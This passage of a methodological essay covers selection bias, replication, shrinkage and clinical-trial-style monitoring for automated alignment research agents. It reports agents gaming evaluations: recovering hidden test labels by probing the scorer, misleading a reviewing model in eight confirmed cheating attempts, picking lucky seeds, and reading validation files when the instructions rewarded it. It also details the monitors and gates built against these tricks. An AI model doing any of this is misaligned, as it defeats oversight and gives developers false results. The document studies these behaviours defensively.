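$$\underbrace{(\text{reported gain} - \text{true gain in the old setting})}_{\text{selection bias}} + \underbrace{(\text{true gain in the old setting} - \text{gain in the new one})}_{\text{failure to transfer}}$$

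Two tests can separate selection bias from a failure to transfer. If a method's reported gain is 5 points, and a developer measures only 2 after retesting it in the original setting with fresh items and new training seeds, selection accounts for 3 points. If the gain then falls to half a point on a larger model, another 1.5 points failed to transfer. A developer who goes straight to the larger model sees only the total drop and may blame the wrong cause. This matters because correcting selection bias takes better measurement, while fixing a failure to transfer means working on the method itself.

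A drug company usually runs a large phase 3 trial only if the smaller phase 2 trial went well, so phase 3 results tend to be less impressive. Suppose a drug's true benefit is 3 units, the phase 2 standard error is 2, and the company goes ahead if the estimate exceeds 3. The phase 2 estimates that lead to a phase 3 trial will then average 4.6, and the phase 3 estimates will average about a third less, even with identical patients. If the company plans phase 3 to have 90% power for a benefit of 4.6, its actual power is 56%. Part of the drop between phases may also be real, because phase 3 trials often enroll more varied patients and measure a different main outcome. An agent will likewise underpower its next experiment if it chooses the sample size using a gain it has just selected for being large.

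The best-documented shortfall in automated alignment research looks mostly like a failure to transfer. In the April 2026 experiments on weak-to-strong supervision, one of the leading methods recovered 78% of the performance gap on chat preferences. The method uses the strong model's own preferences between answers to estimate when the weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, then trains on the corrected labels. When Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise.

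They traced this to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. A second method failed on coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. Luck in scoring would not produce failures with such specific causes. But the agents could query the April test set without limit, so the 78% probably contains some selection bias too. Scoring the method on chat preferences that no agent had queried would show how much.

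For power seeking and privacy, the August held-out benchmarks are unused parts of benchmarks that the agents were optimising for, so a smaller gain on them would point mainly to selection or overfitting. For most of the other failures, the held-out benchmarks come from a different dataset or use a different format, so a smaller gain could equally mean that the method transfers poorly.

### Measuring the winner again

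The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen method again on new items and, if others will build on the method, with new training seeds. The new estimate is unbiased however the agent chose the method, provided the agent reports the result whatever it is. The new estimate must also replace the old one rather than be averaged with it. In the first example, averaging the selected gain of 5 with a fresh result of 2 would give 3.5, which is still 75% too high. If an agent retests its top five methods and reports only the best result, it reintroduces selection bias on a smaller scale.

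The size of a replication depends on the precision required. To measure a gain with a standard error of 1 point, an agent needs about 2,400 items that both models answer, if the models disagree on 24% of them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive for online companies, which would have to repeat experiments on live customers. Replication is usually easier for an alignment agent. In the August system, five new training runs of a winning method would take only 2.5 GPU-hours.

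If no new data is available, the agent can set some aside at the start. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) did this with research agents from Meta that compete in past machine-learning contests. The agents train on 80% of the labelled data. A hidden 10% is used to score their attempts during the search, and another hidden 10% to choose the final submission, which is then scored on the contest's own test set. This leaves the agents a fifth less training data than rival systems, which could use all of it. Even so, the system's average position was above 81.5% of the contest entrants after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest rival, and above 83.1% after 72 hours.

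Besides separating the data, Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave every attempt the same split. In earlier systems, each attempt could split the data differently, so a poor attempt could survive because it drew an easy split. Using the same split removes some of this luck, as shared test items do. They concluded from their experiments that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation and not from memorised data.

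They also cite an earlier finding that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. That figure overstates how much a better choice of submission could have helped, because the same test scores decided the medals. Choosing the submission with the highest test score would have won more medals even if all the submissions were equally good.

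If an agent splits a fixed benchmark, choosing a method on half of the items and measuring it on the other half, the standard error in both steps is about 40% larger than with the full set. The agent will choose the wrong method more often, and its estimate for the chosen method will be unbiased but less precise.

### Correcting the estimate without new data

*Shrinkage* corrects the estimate by pulling it towards what is typical for such methods. If true gains follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the measured gain $x$ has a standard error $\sigma$, the corrected gain is

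$$\frac{\tau^2 x + \sigma^2 m}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $m = 0$ and both $\tau$ and $\sigma$ equal to 2, the formula corrects a measured gain of 5 to 2.5. It needs no adjustment for the gate because it gives the average true gain of all methods that measured 5, and all of those methods passed. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon about product launches, proves that if the company's prior beliefs are right, the total of the corrected effects is unbiased even when it includes only the launched features.

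An agent can estimate $\tau$ from its log, because the variance of the measured gains is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. If 150 measured gains have a standard deviation of 2.8 and a standard error of 2, then $\tau$ is about 2. If the 150 methods were equally good, the measured gains would vary no more than the noise, so the agent would set $\tau$ to about zero and shrink the winner's 9-point lead to almost nothing.

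The log must include the failures, because a distribution fitted only to promoted methods would itself be inflated. The gains must also be comparable. An agent's later methods are often better than its early ones, so shrinking their gains towards the average of the whole run would understate them. The error is largest for a rare breakthrough. With these numbers, a true gain of 10 points would shrink to about 5.

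*Conditional estimates* need no prior. The estimate is the true gain that would make the recorded result typical of methods that pass. Reading the table for the 4-point gate from right to left gives an estimate of 2 points for a recorded gain of 5.1 points, and 8 for a recorded gain of 8.1. Near the pass mark, small differences in the recorded gain change the estimate a lot, because a result that only just passes carries very little information about the true gain. A recorded gain of 5.6 points gives an estimate of 4, 5.0 gives 1.7, and 4.5 gives −3. *MUSE* (2025) cites related techniques that give valid confidence intervals conditional on the selection. All of them need an exact description of the selection rule, which is available for a coded gate but not for an agent that picked a method after reading its logs.

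### A correction for tuned benchmarks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues designed a procedure called SIREN for searches that use a benchmark to tune prompts or programs. It combines data splitting with an average over the best candidates:

1. When the search ends, the agent freezes a shortlist and takes a pool of test items that the search did not use.
2. It splits the pool at random into two halves. Scores on one half give each candidate a weight, with higher scores earning more.
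3. It measures the candidates on the other half and takes the weighted average.
4. It repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results. A simulation that randomly reweights the items gives a confidence interval.

Repeating the split recovers some of the lost precision. In simulations, five splits gave intervals 22% narrower than one split did, and ten narrowed them by only another 4%. In the simulated search with identical candidates, the procedure's error was at most 0.3 points, compared with up to 4 points for the best score.

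The results on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for eleven language models on mathematics and law questions. With one tuning method, the best mathematics score was on average 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN matched it almost exactly. But the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. A candidate that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist. For one model, the best prompt scored 32.4% and the reference was 21.3%. Luck on more than 1,100 items can't explain a gap that large, so most of it must be the real difference between the best prompt and the average one.

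A fairer check compared each method's estimate with the fresh-data performance of the candidate it would deploy. The average error was 0.22 points for the plain best score and 0.24 for SIREN, and each was right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. There was evidently little selection bias to correct with six to ten candidates and a large pool, but there is far more when an agent chooses among 150 candidates using 200 items.

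Weights that favour the winner more strongly make the confidence intervals less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule that always picked the top candidate, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 90% of the time if the two best candidates were close. Their guarantee also applies only once the shortlist is frozen, and they leave fully open-ended searches to future work.

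SIREN needs a pool of unused items. An agent that has one can instead choose its method on the old data and then measure that method once on the whole pool. This gives an unbiased estimate for the method it will promote, with no weights to set. SIREN is more useful for evaluating a whole tuning procedure, for example when a developer wants to know whether a larger search budget is worthwhile.

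## Who sees interim results and who may change the rules

Thresholds, error budgets and corrected estimates work only if the agent can't change them to suit its results. An agent that runs an experiment, watches the scores and controls the stopping rule can relax a threshold after a near miss or switch to a more favourable test. Clinical trials guard against this by keeping interim results from the people who run the trial.

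### Why trials keep interim results secret

A *data monitoring committee* is a group of experts that reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. According to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the sponsor sets up the committee, which should be independent of the sponsor and of the conduct of the trial. The committee is often the only group that can see how patients on each treatment are doing. The sponsor decides whether to act on its recommendations, normally without seeing those results.

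Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets explain in *Data Monitoring Committees* (2018) that early results can mislead and that people who learn of them prejudge the outcome. Fewer patients may then enrol, and more may abandon their treatment. The sponsor also loses some freedom to change the design in response to outside evidence, because nobody can be sure that the interim results didn't influence the change.

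One example is the LIGHT trial, which tested whether a weight-loss drug, naltrexone–bupropion, was safe for the heart. The trial was due to continue until 378 patients had had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The FDA would consider approving the drug after the first quarter of these events, on the understanding that the sponsor kept the results confidential and the trial went on. But more than 100 people saw the first-quarter results, and the sponsor later published them in a filing about a patent that claimed the drug benefited the heart.

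| Period | Events with the drug | Events with placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter only | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

On the day of the filing, the committee was reviewing second-quarter results that pointed the other way. The trial ended early, with 243 events, and could not settle the safety question, so the sponsor needed to run another trial.

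Even a summary can reveal interim results. Suppose doctors expect 15% of untreated cancer patients to survive for two years. If 25% of all the patients in a trial do, anyone can infer that the treatment seems to work. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a funder that asked for a trial's conditional power before granting more money. The board refused because the figure would have revealed the interim results. In the safety audit described earlier, anyone who knows the plan can likewise work out that a conditional power of 35% after 600 conversations means a lead of about 1 point. The committee for RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments, withheld unblinded death rates even from the national regulator, according to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*.

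Many trials are less careful. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement* cites two reviews in which 76% and 60% of adaptive trials did not disclose how they limited this kind of bias. *Exploring factors associated with views on sharing* reports evidence that boards often share revealing results with people outside the board.

The committee itself should see everything. In a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat, statisticians at first hid from the committee which group was taking the drugs. By the time the statisticians revealed this, 33 patients on the drugs had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo. In two other trials that Fleming and colleagues describe, committees with full access noticed that the treatment codes in their reports were swapped.

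### Separate roles for proposing, evaluating and deciding

Only some of these reasons apply to agents' experiments, because test items, unlike human participants, can't drop out after hearing about early results. The main danger is that an agent could use interim scores to change the candidate, the analysis or the time of the next look. A developer can prevent this by dividing up the work.

| Role | What it has access to | What it can change |
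|---|---|---|
| Proposer (the research agent) | Development data, its own notes, the gate's verdicts | The candidate, until the audit begins |
| Evaluator (a program) | The frozen model and the evaluation items | Nothing |
| Decider (a program) | The scores and the written rule | Nothing |
| Developer (people) | The complete log | The rule, for later candidates |

The rule and the log should be in storage that the research agent can't edit. In the April system, Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the agents' sandboxes so that agents couldn't delete them by accident.

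A short program is a better choice than another language model for making the decision, because an agent can try to persuade a language model. In eight of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts in August, an agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. But a program that compares two scores won't detect a swap of the candidate's and incumbent's files, so someone with full access should also read a sample of the answers, as the trial committees did with their reports.

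A separate evaluator can still leak information if the scores it returns are too precise. The April agents had no labels in their sandboxes, but some recovered labels by picking the five test items they were least sure of, trying both answers for each while leaving all other predictions unchanged, and seeing which answer scored higher. The August agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which makes this much harder.

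### The August safeguards

Chen and colleagues put every method through the following steps:

1. The agent writes a *mini-paper* that describes the method, the reasons for it, the training data and the settings. It cites at least five references and contains no results. The system freezes the text before training and later publishes it unchanged with the score.
2. A monitor running on Claude Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, imitates the agent or another frontier model, or generates data with a larger model.
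3. A second monitor compares the code with the mini-paper. It rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run.
4. The approval covers only that exact code. If the agent edits the code, it needs a new approval, and the evaluator refuses to score anything unapproved.
5. The agent trains the model and hands it over. The held-out data belongs to a separate user account on the computer, which only the evaluator can read. The agent gets back summary scores on the other benchmarks.
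6. After the run, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge reads each method's record in chunks and rates each chunk from 1 (legitimate) to 5 (the agent carried out a cheat). A rating of 4 or more on any chunk flags the whole record, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviews it in full.

| Safeguard | Errors it prevents | Errors it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen mini-paper | Inventing a rationale after seeing the score | Writing any number of papers until one method gets lucky |
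| Approval tied to the code | Training on benchmark items, or changing the method after approval | Having the same model scored again |
| Isolated held-out data | Reading the held-out items | Fitting candidates to the other benchmarks through their scores |
| Review after the run | Reporting a result that came from detected cheating | Lucky results obtained in good faith |

The mini-paper resembles a clinical trial protocol, but it has no section for a stopping plan. An agent could add the smallest gain that would count as success, the number of seeds and test items, and the result that would make it give up. The evaluator could then enforce these limits as well as check the code.

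Each approval could also expire after one use, which would have blocked the re-runs of unchanged models. An agent with a good reason to repeat a measurement could ask for five scores in advance.

The review comes too late to protect the search, because by the end of a run other agents may have spent many hours building on a lucky result. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate evaluations or tamper with the scoring.

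None of these safeguards limits who sees the scores. All five agents could see the shared leaderboard, much as if every doctor in a trial received the interim results, so one lucky score could redirect them all.

Sharing seems to help the search, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. They ran each condition only once, and removing the forum took away the other agents' code as well as their scores, so the result doesn't show that agents need to see the scores. A forum could share each method's code with only the gate's verdict, since similar one-bit feedback did no harm in Bertran, Roth and Wu's experiments.

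### Rules that software enforces

The August agents could test as many methods as they liked without using up any error budget. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) proposes software that makes it impossible to run a test without updating the budget. Sargsyan has revised the proposal since November 2025, when it first appeared.

The software's first layer is a small language written in Haskell, a programming language with strict automatic checks. The small language has a single function for testing a hypothesis, which runs the experiment, receives the p-value, calculates the threshold, makes the decision and updates the budget in one operation. There is no command for running the test alone, and the program stops if the update breaks the protocol.

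The threshold comes from LORD, an online rule for the false discovery rate that Javanmard and Montanari introduced alongside LOND:

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting budget, $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ are the positions of earlier discoveries in the series, and the shares $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ add up to 1. Each discovery raises all later thresholds and raises the next one most. In Sargsyan's illustration, α is 5% and the starting budget is 0.5%, so the first hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.00027. It passes, which raises the threshold for the second to 0.0025. The second hypothesis's p-value of 0.048 would pass an uncorrected test but fails here.

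The second layer controls access to the data. Before the agent writes any code, the software generates a fixed program with gaps for the agent to fill. The agent's code receives only exploration data. The fixed program then loads a separate validation set for each hypothesis and runs the statistical test itself.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were real effects. Testing each at the 5% level without correction detected 64% of the real effects, with a false discovery rate of 41%. The software's rule, LORD, detected only 29%, with a false discovery rate of 1.1%, so it was stricter than the 5% limit required. In a typical run, the uncorrected tests would find about 128 real effects and 90 false ones, and LORD would find about 58 real effects and at most one or two false ones.

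Those simulated p-values were valid by design. When Sargsyan tested five ways of improving a wine classifier, an invalid test made the budget ineffective. It compared models on 30 overlapping splits of the data as if the splits were independent, and three of the five ideas passed even LORD's strict thresholds. None passed under a valid test on separate data, which gave p-values between 0.125 and 1. When the models were equally good, the invalid test reported a difference 37% of the time at a nominal 5% level, compared with 4.9% for the valid test. With a larger dataset, which left about 720 validation examples per hypothesis, the valid test detected all three real improvements and accepted neither of the two useless changes.

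Sargsyan also checked whether an agent could read the validation data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the exact location of the validation file and wrote 50 programs under each set of instructions. With ordinary instructions, none of the programs tried to open the file. When the instructions rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find, every working program read the file. In a sandbox that did not contain the file, none of the same programs could read it.

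The software doesn't yet use this sandbox, so Sargsyan's other experiments relied on the fixed program to keep the data apart. An agent can also get around the sandbox if the validation data is public, or define a very weak baseline that any candidate would beat. A promotion gate can prevent the use of a weak baseline by loading the incumbent itself. The small size of separate validation sets is harder to avoid. If 10,000 items are divided among 160 candidates, each gets about 62.

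### Whether agents can choose the statistics themselves

A fixed test would matter less if agents reliably picked valid tests. Miao, Mu and colleagues measured this in *Fisher-R1* (August 2026) with 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent gets a question and a dataset, and has to choose a test, run it, report a p-value and decide whether the effect is significant. They also trained their own model, Fisher-R1, on simulated tasks of this kind.

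| Model | Easy tasks: right conclusion | Easy tasks: accurate p-value too | Hard tasks: right conclusion | Hard tasks: accurate p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Fisher-R1 (14 billion parameters) | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4 did little better than chance on the hard tasks, where guessing would give the right conclusion half the time. In one example, it identified a few extreme values in a cancer dataset but still fitted a straight line, and reported a highly significant link that depended on those values. A rank-based test found no significant link. Stronger models have come out since, so the best current agents may do better.

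Most of the errors were in judgement. A smaller version of Fisher-R1 failed 213 tasks, 78 because it used the wrong method or model specification and 65 because it mishandled bad data. Miao and colleagues found no failures caused by arithmetic alone. A gate that uses the same test every time removes most of these choices. The tasks did not cover correction for multiple comparisons, so they don't show whether an agent could manage an error budget over a long run.

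The answer keys come from published analyses, and a different analysis is not necessarily wrong. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, February 2026) measured how much the choice of analysis matters. Four language models tested fixed hypotheses on three datasets, 4,946 times in all. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate but left the rest of the analysis open. They varied the instructions from sceptical to openly encouraging a search for a favourable result. An AI auditor then removed analyses with serious faults, which left 67%.

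The share of passing analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the two extreme framings, depending on the dataset. On a dataset about programming with AI help, agents that wanted a positive result removed outliers more often. On a dataset about football referees, the sceptical agents more often grouped repeated observations of the same player, which widens the uncertainty. An alignment agent must also choose whether to group results when several test items come from one scenario.

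These gaps overstate the variation among agents with neutral instructions, because the most extreme prompt encouraged the agents to cheat. But an agent that earns a reward for each promotion has a similar incentive without such a prompt. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses written under the extreme prompt, compared with 23% under neutral instructions, and a large gap remained among those it approved. So a developer can't rely on an audit of the finished analysis. The gate should also specify how to treat outliers, missing answers and related items before any scores arrive.

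### Fixed decisions and free research

Anthropic's April agents did better without a prescribed workflow, which seems to suggest the opposite. Wen and colleagues saw this difference in many development runs but did not confirm it at full scale. The workflow they tried had fixed steps: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick check, train in full, analyse and repeat.

The finding is good evidence against telling an agent how to spend its time. It is much weaker evidence about fixed rules for promotion, because both groups had their work scored the same way. The comparison may also overstate how well the freer agents did, since agents could raise their scores by picking lucky seeds, and more freedom gives them more chances to do so.

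Even in April, agents that each started with a different, loosely worded research direction improved faster and ended with a higher score than agents without one. A long list of specific ideas written in advance made the results much worse. In August, starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference.

A decision rule can still get in the way of research if it applies too early. If every quick pilot counted as a test and used up part of the error budget, an agent would run fewer of these valuable pilots. Only submitting a frozen candidate should therefore use the budget. The August system nearly made this distinction, but it required a mini-paper and an approval for every method, including those the agent only wanted to try out. Chen and colleagues tested removing the forum, the literature review and internet access, but not the mini-papers or approvals, so it is unknown how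 much those two safeguards hindered research.

### Changing a rule in the middle of a run

No plan for a long run will anticipate everything. A marking program may turn out to have a bug, or the developer may cut the compute budget. Whether an experiment has to restart depends on what changed and on which interim results the person or agent making the change had already seen.

| Change | What has to restart |
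|---|---|
| A stricter threshold, an extra safety check or an earlier futility stop | Nothing |
| New thresholds for candidates not yet tested, within the same total budget | Nothing |
| A looser threshold or a larger maximum sample, chosen after seeing results | The candidate's audit, on new data |
| An edit to the candidate | The candidate's audit, on new data |
| A repaired marking program | The marking of both models |
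| A different benchmark | The audit, including the incumbent's scores |

The first change is safe because it can only make a false promotion less likely. An agent that sees a candidate do something dangerous in an audit can therefore stop at once.

The second works because each threshold is still fixed before its data arrive. Suppose a run has a familywise error budget of 5% and has tested 40 candidates at 0.05% each. It has used 2%, and the developer may divide the remaining 3% among later candidates however they like, even based on earlier results, as long as each candidate is tested on new data.

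If an agent plans a 5% test but loosens the threshold to 10% whenever the p-value falls between the two, its real error rate is 10%, even if it records a reason for the change. A failed audit stays in the log and counts towards the error budget, because otherwise the agent could keep amending the plan and starting again.

An agent that checks the marking program only when its candidate loses will mostly find bugs whose repair helps the candidate. If a disappointing result prompted the search, the agent should therefore repair the program and repeat the comparison on new items. If the agent found the bug in a routine check, it only needs to repair the program and mark the existing answers again.

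The research agent can ask for a rule change and give its reasons, but a person without access to the current candidate's scores should decide. The log should record the decision before the next look at the results.
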